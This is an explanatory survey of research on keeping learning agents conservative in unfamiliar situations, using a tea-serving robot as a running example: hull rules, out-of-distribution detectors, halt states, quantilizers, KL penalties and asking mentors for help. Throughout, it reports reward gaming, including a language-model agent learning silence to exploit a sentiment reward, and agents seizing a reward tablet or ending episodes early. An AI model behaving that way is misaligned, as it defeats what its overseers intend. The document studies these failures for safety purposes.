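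The rule also excludes harmless improvements. A run that delivers four cups in four minutes without a spill, (4, 0, 4, 0), is truly worth 16 − 2 = 14 points, but no average of the examples has more than three cups. The best plan the rule allows is worth 10 points, and the robot has already carried it out. Three examples form only a flat triangle, so delivering the same three cups in 3.9 minutes instead of 4 would also break the rule. With k features, the hull has no volume until there are at least k + 1 examples.

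The examples are enough to score the four-cup run if the reward is a weighted sum. The run's totals are twice those of the first attempt minus twice those of the third, so its score should be 2 × 10 − 2 × 3 = 14. The absolute values of the multipliers add up to 4, so the error is at most 4(δ + ε). If the watchers are accurate to within half a point and the fit is exact, the run is worth at least 12, which is still more than the first attempt's 10.

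An engineer could therefore allow any plan that a combination of the examples can reproduce, and subtract the largest possible error from the plan's learned score. This rule still excludes the shortcut, because no combination of these examples contains a broken vase. But this looser rule relies more on the linear formula. If only three people want tea, the fourth cup earns nothing and the run is worth 10, not 14.

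### Questions that the examples leave open

Soares and Fallenstein named the general problem *inductive ambiguity identification* in 2014, and Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues kept the name in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They want a system that detects when its examples do not settle a case and queries a person about it. They illustrate this with a well-known parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The photographs of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to tell bright images from dark ones. A better system would have reported that its examples included no Soviet tanks under cloud.

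KWIK learning ("knows what it knows") handles the tank example correctly. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and a person supplies the label. If the labels are free of errors, each of these labels rules out at least one hypothesis, because the hypotheses disagreed. A learner that starts with N hypotheses, one of them correct, therefore asks at most N − 1 questions and never gives a wrong answer. If one hypothesis is about tank type and another is about brightness, the learner asks about the first picture of an American tank in sunshine, and the label rules out one of the two.

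The same reasoning works for linear rewards, even though there are infinitely many possible weights. If the scores are exact, all the remaining weights give a plan the same score exactly when its feature totals are a linear combination of the totals already scored. The agent asks only about plans that fail this test, so with k features it asks at most k questions. After its three examples, the tea robot would output 14 for the four-cup run and ⊥ for the shortcut. Once the watchers have scored the shortcut at −39, the scores determine all four weights and the robot has no more questions.

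Taylor and colleagues point out that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple kinds of hypothesis, such as small finite sets or linear rules with few dimensions. The guarantee also fails if none of the hypotheses is right. One variant relaxes this requirement, but may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features. They also consider conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels that contains the correct one, for example, about 95% of the time. They regard this guarantee as too weak where a single error could be very harmful. The method also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which would no longer be true if the Soviets began disguising their tanks to fool the network.

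The agenda also proposes research on *conservative concepts*. Suppose a machine has to make screwdrivers after training on 10,000 objects that are screwdrivers and 10,000 that are not. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept a tiny screwdriver, which is cheaper to make. The strictest rule accepts only the 10,000 originals, none of which the machine can reproduce exactly. A conservative concept would lie between these extremes, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that it might include only unambiguously positive cases. They leave open whether there is a natural definition of the right amount of caution. For the tea robot, the hull is close to the strict extreme, and the unrestricted learned reward is at the loose one.

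### Measuring unfamiliarity without simple features

A robot that works from camera images needs some other measure of how far a situation is from its examples. Engineers can train a model to estimate the probability density of images and distrust those with a low density. They can also use the features inside a neural network to measure the distance between a new image and the old ones, or measure how much the predictions of an ensemble of models differ.

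A common distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the way features normally vary together. If f is the list of features for the new image, μ is their average over the examples and Σ is their covariance matrix, then

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An image in which both are one unit above average has a squared distance of 1.05. If one is a unit above average and the other a unit below, the squared distance is 20, even though each feature is still only one unit from its average.

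Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) applied this distance in *VLA-FAIL* to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their detector needs only the policy's training data, not recordings of failures. They tested it on six real tasks with two policies, using roughly 80 attempts for each policy and task. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over settings from strict to lenient. The distance detector scored 1.00 with one policy on a kitchen task but 0.58 with the other on a task with cups. Random alarms would score about as high as the failure rate, so the same score can mean different things on different tasks.

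Seligmann and colleagues stress that a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen and fail in a familiar one, for instance by producing incoherent movements, so they added a second alarm. The policy plans a batch of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep differing, something is probably wrong. Using both alarms raised the score on the cups task from 0.78 to 0.93 with one policy, but only from 0.58 to 0.63 with the other. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that also detects inconsistent actions. It adds a vision-language model to check the video for a lack of progress, since a robot can act consistently without advancing the task.

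*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses distance in a similar way for software agents. It builds the reference set from successful runs only and scores each new run by its most unusual step. The aim is to catch silent failures, in which the agent misses its goal without an error message or crash.

The alarm threshold is another source of error, because engineers usually set it on data from known conditions. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that failure detectors calibrated this way can warn late or not at all when the scene or the wording of the instruction changes. Training the detector on altered scenes and instructions made it more reliable, and altering both together helped more than altering either alone. This improves detection of the kinds of change the engineers thought to try.

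In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that training a network only on familiar categories does not push it to learn what distinguishes them from unfamiliar ones. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from trucks do not separate cats from dogs, so the dogs looked like cats. Given one dog and one familiar image, the Mahalanobis distance ranked the dog as less familiar only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

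Li and colleagues then measured how much of the problem a better distance could solve. Using four networks trained on a large set of photographs, they fitted a classifier to the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. On the harder sets of images, the classifier still could not separate the two groups cleanly, so the features lacked the information needed to do so. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in the features improved it by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image were poor for others, and choosing them requires examples of the images to be detected.

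They conclude that larger networks, more data and ensembles do not remove the difficulty. Several networks can agree that a dog is a cat if none of them has learned the difference. Estimating density can also fail, since earlier studies found that some density models rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. These tests used image classifiers, and a robot's policy may retain more detail about its surroundings. But the tea robot could have the same problem, because training a network to carry cups does little to make it represent whether the object beside the route is a vase or a plastic bucket.

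Even a good detector produces many false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of unfamiliar situations and 5% of familiar ones, and one situation in a thousand is unfamiliar. In 100,000 situations, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more unfamiliar situations through.

### Planning with a halt state

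A detector that runs only while the robot is moving may raise the alarm too late, when the vase is already falling. Using the detector during planning is better, because the robot can then avoid routes that lead to unfamiliar situations. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) does this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out.

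Their method first learns a model P̂ of how the world responds to actions. It then divides all pairs of state s and action a into known and unknown. A pair counts as known if the engineer can guarantee that the model's probabilities for the next state are within α of the true ones. The planner works in an altered version of the learned world with an extra state, HALT:

next state = HALT, if (s, a) is unknown or s is already HALT
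next state drawn from P̂(· | s, a), otherwise
reward = −κ in HALT, and r(s, a) everywhere else

An agent that enters HALT never leaves, so it receives a reward of −κ at every step from then on, for a discounted total of −κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, that total is −10. This is an example of pessimism, because the planner treats anything it cannot predict as terrible.

If no real reward is below −κ, nothing that could happen after an unknown action is worse than halting. The value of a policy in the altered world is therefore close to a lower bound on its real value. If rewards lie between −R and R and κ = R, Kidambi and colleagues prove that

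value in altered world ≤ real value + 2R/(1 − γ) × D + 2γR/(1 − γ)² × α

where D is the error in the learned distribution of starting states. Both error terms shrink as the recordings accumulate. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the last term is 1.8, on a scale where returns run from −10 to 10.

The price of this caution depends on how soon the best policy would need to enter unknown territory. If T is the number of steps before it does so, the loss is at most

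2R/(1 − γ) × average of γᵀ

plus the smaller errors from the learned model and the planner. With the same numbers, this term is about 7 if the best policy enters unknown territory after ten steps, and 0.1 if it does so after fifty. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method using only the recordings can do much better in the worst case.

Unlike the hull rule, a halt state lets the robot take small risks. Suppose a fast route is worth 5 unless it leads straight into an unknown state, and a slow, fully known route is worth 4. If HALT is worth −10, the planner takes the fast route when the chance of reaching an unknown state is below 1 in 15. If κ is 100, HALT is worth −1,000 and that chance must be below about 1 in 1,000. An engineer who sets κ from everyday rewards, such as points for spills, will make the robot far too willing to enter a region where it might scald someone.

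In practice, nobody can guarantee that a learned model is accurate, so Kidambi and colleagues train four neural networks to predict the next state. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, they treat the pair of state and action as unknown. They tested the method on four simulated walking robots, with five sets of recordings for each, and it had the best average result in 12 of the 20 cases. Learning stayed stable with the halt state. A planner without it did well at first, but on three of the four robots its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, probably because it had begun to exploit errors in the learned model.

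Good recordings still mattered a great deal. This table compares the average return after training on recordings of a partly trained policy and on equally large recordings of random movement:

| Simulated robot | Random movement | Partly trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,354 | 3,642 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,698 | 6,028 |
| Walker | 1,290 | 3,709 |
| Ant | 1,001 | 3,663 |

MOReL assumes that the reward function is known, so its detector measures only whether the robot can predict what will happen. If the recordings include several vases falling over but the watchers never scored those attempts, the networks will agree about how a vase falls. The shortcut then counts as known, even though the labels don't show how bad it is to break a vase. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a version that learns the reward along with the model and proves a performance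 guarantee for it. For the tea robot, an engineer could also send a plan to HALT whenever an ensemble of reward models disagrees about it.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its type. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant of the halt state in which an unknown action ends the attempt and the agent receives zero reward from then on instead of a penalty. This deters the agent only if carrying on would earn more than zero. The tea robot loses half a point per minute, so on a long walk with nothing left to deliver, it would score better by taking an unknown action and ending the attempt.

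### Sampling from what a trusted person might do

With either the hull or the halt state, the robot still chooses the highest-scoring plan that remains. If the detector misses a bad plan whose learned score is mistakenly the highest, the robot will choose that plan every time. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method that needs no detector. Her *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), chooses at random from the best fraction q of the actions that some trusted source might take.

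Let D(a) be the probability that a careful person would choose action a. The quantilizer ranks the actions by learned reward and keeps the top ones until their probabilities under D add up to q. It then picks one of these in proportion to D. Dividing by q makes the new probabilities Q(a) add up to 1, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

(If the cut-off falls within an action, the quantilizer keeps only part of that action's probability.) Suppose each action also has a hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0 that the learned reward omits. The expected cost under the quantilizer is

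Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

which is 1/q times the person's own expected cost. The bound holds for every possible cost, so nobody has to know what the cost is. If a person takes the vase shortcut once in 10,000 deliveries and a broken vase costs 50 points, their expected cost is 0.005 points per delivery. A robot that maximises the faulty reward takes the shortcut every time and costs 50. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in 100 deliveries, and its expected cost is at most 0.5.

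A smaller q gives a higher learned reward and a weaker bound. For a given bound, no policy gets a higher learned reward than the quantilizer, because it gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit D(a)/q permits before giving any to lower-ranked ones. Taylor and colleagues consider the choice of D the main difficulty. Random choices from D have to be safe, and the best 1% of them must also be likely to accomplish the task. If people succeed at something only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that succeeds reliably needs a q of about one in a million, and the bound then allows a million times the person's expected harm.

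The bound also weakens when the robot makes many decisions in a row. With q = 0.5, each choice can be at most twice as likely as it would be for the person, but a sequence of 20 choices can be up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to whole plans keeps the factor at 2, but then D has to be a distribution over whole plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

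*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers learned rewards that omit benefits as well as costs. Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden cost of 10 and the other half a hidden benefit of 10. The hidden effects of the person's actions average zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half and average −10. Carey proves that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the person has any guarantee.

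Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. One rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward instead of hopping. Another used a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the faulty reward. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer was much better at hopping than an agent that simply imitated people, but on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only the pinball task met the conditions of the theorem. The trained networks only approximate a true quantilizer, and Carey notes that the theorem's guarantee does not cover the resulting errors.

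### Penalising divergence from a reference policy

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. They choose a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

maximise average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is in nats if the logarithms are natural. For a single choice, the policy that maximises this objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

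Suppose the reference policy takes the vase shortcut once in 10,000 deliveries and the slow route otherwise, and the learned reward is 11 for the shortcut and 10 for the slow route. The new policy takes the shortcut about 0.03% of the time if β is 1, and 69% of the time if β is 0.1. An action with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, because any increase would make the divergence infinite.

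The penalty limits the average divergence from the reference, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can diverge from its reference by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, and takes the shortcut at most 1% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could take it 57% of the time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues raise a more serious objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). The reference policy is normally a model trained to imitate trusted people, so the penalty keeps the agent close to the model rather than to the people. Suppose the people never knock over a vase but the model gives it a 1% chance. The model is still a good imitation by the usual measure, with KL(people ‖ model) ≈ 0.01. An agent that copies the model exactly incurs no penalty, yet KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite because the agent sometimes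 does something the people never do. Quantilizers have the same flaw: if D comes from this model and q is 0.01, the quantilizer could knock over a vase every time.

One might expect more training data to solve this by making the imitation more accurate. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator, it hardly helps. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, and gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs. Take any hypothesis ν that has predicted the people well, and some event E that has never happened, such as a power cut during a delivery. Now construct a second hypothesis, ν′, which matches ν until E happens and afterwards predicts whatever behaviour earns close to the maximum reward. If writing this switch takes Δ extra bits of program, then

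weight of ν′ ≥ 2^(−Δ) × weight of ν

Both hypotheses have made identical predictions so far, so existing data cannot change the ratio of their weights. After the first power cut, the imitator therefore still assigns some probability to reward-seeking behaviour that the people would never show. An agent can switch to that behaviour with a total divergence of roughly Δ bits, which is small if the event and the reward function are both simple to describe. As more data arrives, the simplest unprecedented events occur, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows extraordinarily slowly.

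They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A separate program rewarded the agent according to how positive the student's replies sounded. Instead of penalizing the agent's divergence from the original model, they limited it to a total of either 10 or 20 nats per episode of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

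With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the two exchanged empty messages until the episode ended. The program scored the student's silence as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used much of the agent's budget. After that, the original model gave further silence a high probability, so each additional empty message used very little. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time.

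A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event certain if its probability under the original model is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that many real conversations contain a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer conversations, silence stayed about equally frequent with the smaller budget and became more frequent with the larger one. A small average penalty per word can therefore be misleading, because a single switch in behaviour that adds little to the penalty can change everything that follows.

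The experiment supports only part of the theory. It used one language model and seven training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. They acknowledge that Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward. The theorem assumes unlimited computation, and a real network might rule out strange behaviour that the ideal imitator has to keep considering. A very tight budget would still prevent the switch, but it would prevent most improvement too. Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent would then raise the probability only of actions that maximise the faulty reward, even if the reference were the trusted people themselves.

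Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible given the data, and assigns each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. If three plausible hypotheses put the chance of knocking over the vase at 0, 1% and 3%, an ordinary imitator that weights them equally uses 1.3%, while the pessimistic one uses 0. As long as the true description of the people is in the set, no action gets a higher probability than the people would give it, so

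KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ people)

and a budget measured against the imitator also limits divergence from the people. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a person for help. In a situation where the hypotheses disagree completely, it can do nothing else.

Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of networks could stand in for the set of plausible hypotheses, but the guarantee would fail if every network made the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

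## What can the agent do when a situation is unfamiliar?

A robot that has recognised an unfamiliar situation can stop, switch to a routine that its designers trust, or ask a person. In a kitchen, stopping is usually harmless. If the tea robot finds a strange object on the floor, it can let the tea go cold and stand still with the cup until somebody comes.

A car that stops in its lane on a motorway because its cameras show something strange can cause a fatal crash. At 110 km/h, a driver behind who takes two seconds to react will travel 61 metres before braking. The halt state that some planners use doesn't help, because it exists only in the planner's model of the world. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is a better routine, but the car has to recognise the shoulder and the traffic beside it, and some motorways have no shoulder. If the car keeps driving at 110 km/h and asks a remote operator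 who needs ten seconds to understand the scene, it will travel about 300 metres before the answer arrives, so it also needs something safe to do while it waits.

Some theoretical work assumes that the agent has a safe fallback. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026), Liaw and Plaut give the agent a fallback that may earn little reward but never causes a catastrophe, and they prove that the agent can reach optimal performance in the long run without a mentor. Doing nothing may be such a fallback for the tea robot, but not for the car.

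Language models that act on a computer can often stop without becoming much less helpful. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told such agents that they could quit, and should if they could not rule out harm. Safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Without the instruction, the agents tended to carry on even when it was dangerous.

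### Why trial and error is not enough

Suppose the tea robot starts work in a house with two unmarked switches, one that turns on the kettle and one that permanently burns out the wiring. In another house that looks the same, the switches are reversed. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state like the burnt-out house a *trap*, and uses a similar pair of worlds to show that no learning algorithm can do well in both. If the robot always tries the left switch, it loses everything in one of the houses. If it chooses at random, it loses on average half of what it could have earned in each house, and if it leaves both switches alone, it earns nothing.

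Theorists measure such losses by *regret*, the reward that a reference policy would have earned minus the reward that the agent earned. They usually prove that the average regret per step approaches zero. An agent that loses √T points over T steps meets this standard, even though it would lose 1,000 points over a million steps. That loss is acceptable if every mistake is as minor as spilling a cup, but not if one of them scalds a child.

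*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier guarantees avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Many assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that somebody periodically resets it. Others compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. Once the robot has burnt out the wiring, all its actions are equally worthless, so by this measure they are all optimal.

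### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's solution lets the agent hand individual decisions to an advisor. In an early version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor knew the reward function, and the advisor's most likely action always had to be the best one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) let the agent see the rewards and required much less of the advisor. A "sane" advisor never enters a trap and, in every state, has at least a small probability ε of taking an optimal action.

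The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At intervals it picks one at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it acts, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor. When the true hypothesis is on the list, this check keeps the agent out of traps, because a sane advisor never takes an action that leads into one.

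With the two switches, the robot might pick the hypothesis that the left one is safe. Under the other hypothesis, the advisor would never press it, so the robot delegates to the advisor. The advisor presses the left switch, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the robot never has to ask about the switches again.

Kosoy proves that regret grows roughly as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4), where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the number of steps over which rewards matter. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives 1,000 points of regret and ten delegations. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, five actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 35 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1.

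Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance, even if its advisor usually does worse. If someone in the household takes the best route once in twenty deliveries and is slow but safe the rest of the time, the robot can learn to take the best route every time. But the proof needs finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and MIRI says the models still make many unrealistic assumptions. The advisor must also already be able to avoid any catastrophe, and Kosoy concedes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that real people do not meet this requirement.

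### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do not need a finite list. Their agent considers a countable set of world models, which can include roughly every world that a computer program could describe. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. The agent updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule, then keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It judges each policy by the worst expected return that any of these models predicts, and prefers the policy

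π = argmax over policies of (minimum over the kept models of expected return)

Suppose the tea robot has four models of what happens if it takes the shortcut past the vase, with returns on a scale from 0 to 1:

| World model | Probability | Shortcut | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about the vase | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The household likes the vase a little | 20% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| All reward ends if the vase breaks | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
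| All reward ends if the robot leaves the kitchen | 2% | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would average over the models and take the shortcut, which scores 0.77 against 0.59 for the slow way. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 keeps only the top two models and also takes the shortcut, whose worst score is 0.7. With β = 0.95, it adds the third model, which lowers the shortcut's worst score to 0, so it goes the slow way. With β = 0.99, it keeps all four models, both routes have a worst score of 0, and it asks for help.

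The agent always defers when its best worst-case score is zero. It can also defer when the mentor might do better. It picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the return X that such a mentor would get in such a world. If Y is its own best worst-case score and Z is a random positive number, it defers when

X > Y + Z

and the mentor then chooses the action. With β = 0.95, Y is 0.6. If the robot picks the model in which nobody cares about the vase, and a mentor who would take the shortcut, X is 0.9. If Z is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the robot asks 15% of the time. Without these questions, a pessimistic agent might never learn that something it fears is harmless.

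Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, starting from whatever situation the agent has reached. They also prove that the probability of asking approaches zero, though the questions may never stop. If the probability at step t were 1/t, the expected number of questions would be about 14 in the first million steps and would keep growing without limit. Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2020), also published a less technical account under the same title. In a comment there, Rohin Shah summarises the result as the agent asking finitely many questions, which is stronger than what the paper proves.

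### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns an event E that has never happened before, such as a fire in the kitchen. One of the agent's world models matches the true world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before the first fire can distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, c. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model, and any action that causes a fire has a worst-case score of zero. The agent then chooses another action or asks the mentor.

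Cohen and colleagues later used almost the same construction to show how an imitator can go wrong after an unprecedented event. The untestable hypothesis makes the agent cautious here, but in the later work it let an agent misbehave with little penalty.

If w is the initial probability of the true world model, the agent is never the first to cause E, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

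If c is 0.001 and w is 0.01, β has to be 0.9999999 for this probability to be 99%. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first would allow a lower β, because the true model gains probability as evidence accumulates. If it reaches 50% before the agent takes over, β = 0.999995 is enough. Nobody has to describe the fire to the agent, or even think of it, but calculating the right β requires some idea of how complex the event is.

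The guarantee covers only events that are simple enough to recognise. The designers limit computing time and memory, and the agent considers every world model that runs within those limits. A model in which reward ends after a fire must check the robot's history at each step to see whether a fire has occurred. If the check for an event exceeds the limits, the agent considers no such model for it, and the theorem does not apply to that event.

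Delayed effects are harder to cover. If the robot leaves a cloth beside the hob and a fire starts an hour later, no fire has happened when it puts the cloth down. Cohen points out that "taking an action that will probably cause a fire" is also an event, and it happens at once. But recognising that event may require simulating the next hour, which can exceed limits that a smoke detector would easily meet. The theorem would even permit the robot to leave the cloth there and hand control to the mentor just as the cloth caught fire, although the robot would have some reason to avoid this because one of its models predicts no reward afterwards.

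This protection also ends once an event has a precedent, so if the mentor knocks over a vase, the agent is no longer protected against knocking one over. "Knocking over the blue vase" may still be unprecedented, but it is a more complicated event, so a given β protects against it less well.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally, as motivation rather than proof, that pessimism would discourage the agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose the household enters its marks on a tablet. In one world model, reward might depend on how satisfied the household is, and in another, on the numbers in the tablet. An ordinary agent could gain by trying out the tablet to learn which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models expects a low worst-case reward from taking the tablet, because this would annoy the household and so earn little reward under the first model.

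Nobody can run the agent as specified, because updating such a large set of world models and planning with them are both intractable. The approximate algorithm in the paper searches every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a horizon. With five actions, 100 possible observations and ten levels of reward, there are about 10³⁷ sequences of only ten steps. Cohen warns that the safety results might not hold for practical approximations, and that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might not be useful. Shah adds that such an agent might defer every time.

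### Advice that carries over to similar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid reasoning about world models altogether. Their agent knows only how far its current situation is from those in which it has asked for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these probabilities:

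chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that takes 1,000 actions in a row, each 99.9% safe, has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to approach zero as T grows, where regret is now the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. To achieve this, the agent must know roughly how long it will operate and be more careful when that period is longer.

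They assume *local generalisation*, meaning that the mentor's advice for one situation remains nearly as safe in a similar one. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and x′ is an earlier situation, then

|safety of π(x) in x − safety of π(x′) in x| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Suppose the mentor has said that the robot can keep walking when a child is one metre away, and L is 0.02 per metre. Following the same advice at 95 centimetres adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe. The assumption fails where danger changes abruptly, for example when a cup moves a millimetre past the point where it tips off the table. Plaut and colleagues reply that the cup's two positions would be far apart in a good description of the situation. The agent needs accurate distances, but it does not need to know L or have the whole description.

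The similarity assumption alone is not enough to keep an agent safe if it rarely asks for help. For example, a line of situations could be divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action that reveals nothing about the others. The risk of catastrophe from a wrong action is zero at the edge of a section and rises to at most 0.00005 in the middle, which satisfies the assumption with L = 1. Over a million steps, an agent that asks in only 1,000 sections has to guess in the other 9,000. It acts wrongly about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 0.000025, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, compared with 100% for the mentor. Plaut and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, without further assumptions, any agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

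They therefore also assume that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent predicts the mentor's action from previous answers, and looks for the nearest situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If this is further away than a threshold, the agent asks. Otherwise it acts on its prediction. It also asks at random occasionally, so that it keeps learning in familiar territory. Learning limits how many mistakes it makes, and the threshold limits how dangerous each one can be:

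total added risk ≤ L × threshold × number of mistakes

A lower threshold makes each mistake safer but requires more questions. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues choose a threshold that shrinks as T grows, and prove that the number of questions grows no faster than about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. This table shows what that means for a million decisions, ignoring constants:

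| Measurements | Questions | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

With ten measurements, the agent must make 10⁴⁴ decisions before the share falls to 1%. The number of small regions needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, and the agent may have to ask in most of them. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent data before it starts, so that it doesn't need to cover the whole space with questions. Recordings of the mentor at work would suit their algorithm, which learns from actions. The algorithm would need changes to use marks for the robot's own attempts, because a low mark doesn't show what the mentor would have done.

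The 2025 paper also extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but proceeds separately, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps losing points as long as the mentor stays out of one. This is a stricter test than Cohen and Hutter's performance result, which compares the two from wherever the agent has ended up. The stronger result assumes accurate distances, which existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs are far from providing.

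*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) tests asking for help in CoinRun, a game where agents can learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. Sophisticated detectors were poor at deciding when to ask. A simple rule of asking after a long time on a level without finishing it did better. The rule works because an agent that has missed the coin can still get help. It would be useless for the two switches, where the agent cannot recover from its first mistake.

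### What caution costs

Every question takes somebody's time. Suppose a delivery involves 200 decisions, an answer takes 30 seconds, and a person could carry the tea in two minutes. The robot saves time only if it asks fewer than four questions per delivery, or about 2% of its decisions. With two measurements, the share of decisions that need a question under the formula above does not fall to 2% until the robot has made about 16 billion decisions, or 78 million deliveries. The formula describes the worst case, and a robot in one ordinary kitchen should need far fewer questions. But the household would have to measure how many, because the theorem does not guarantee a useful number.

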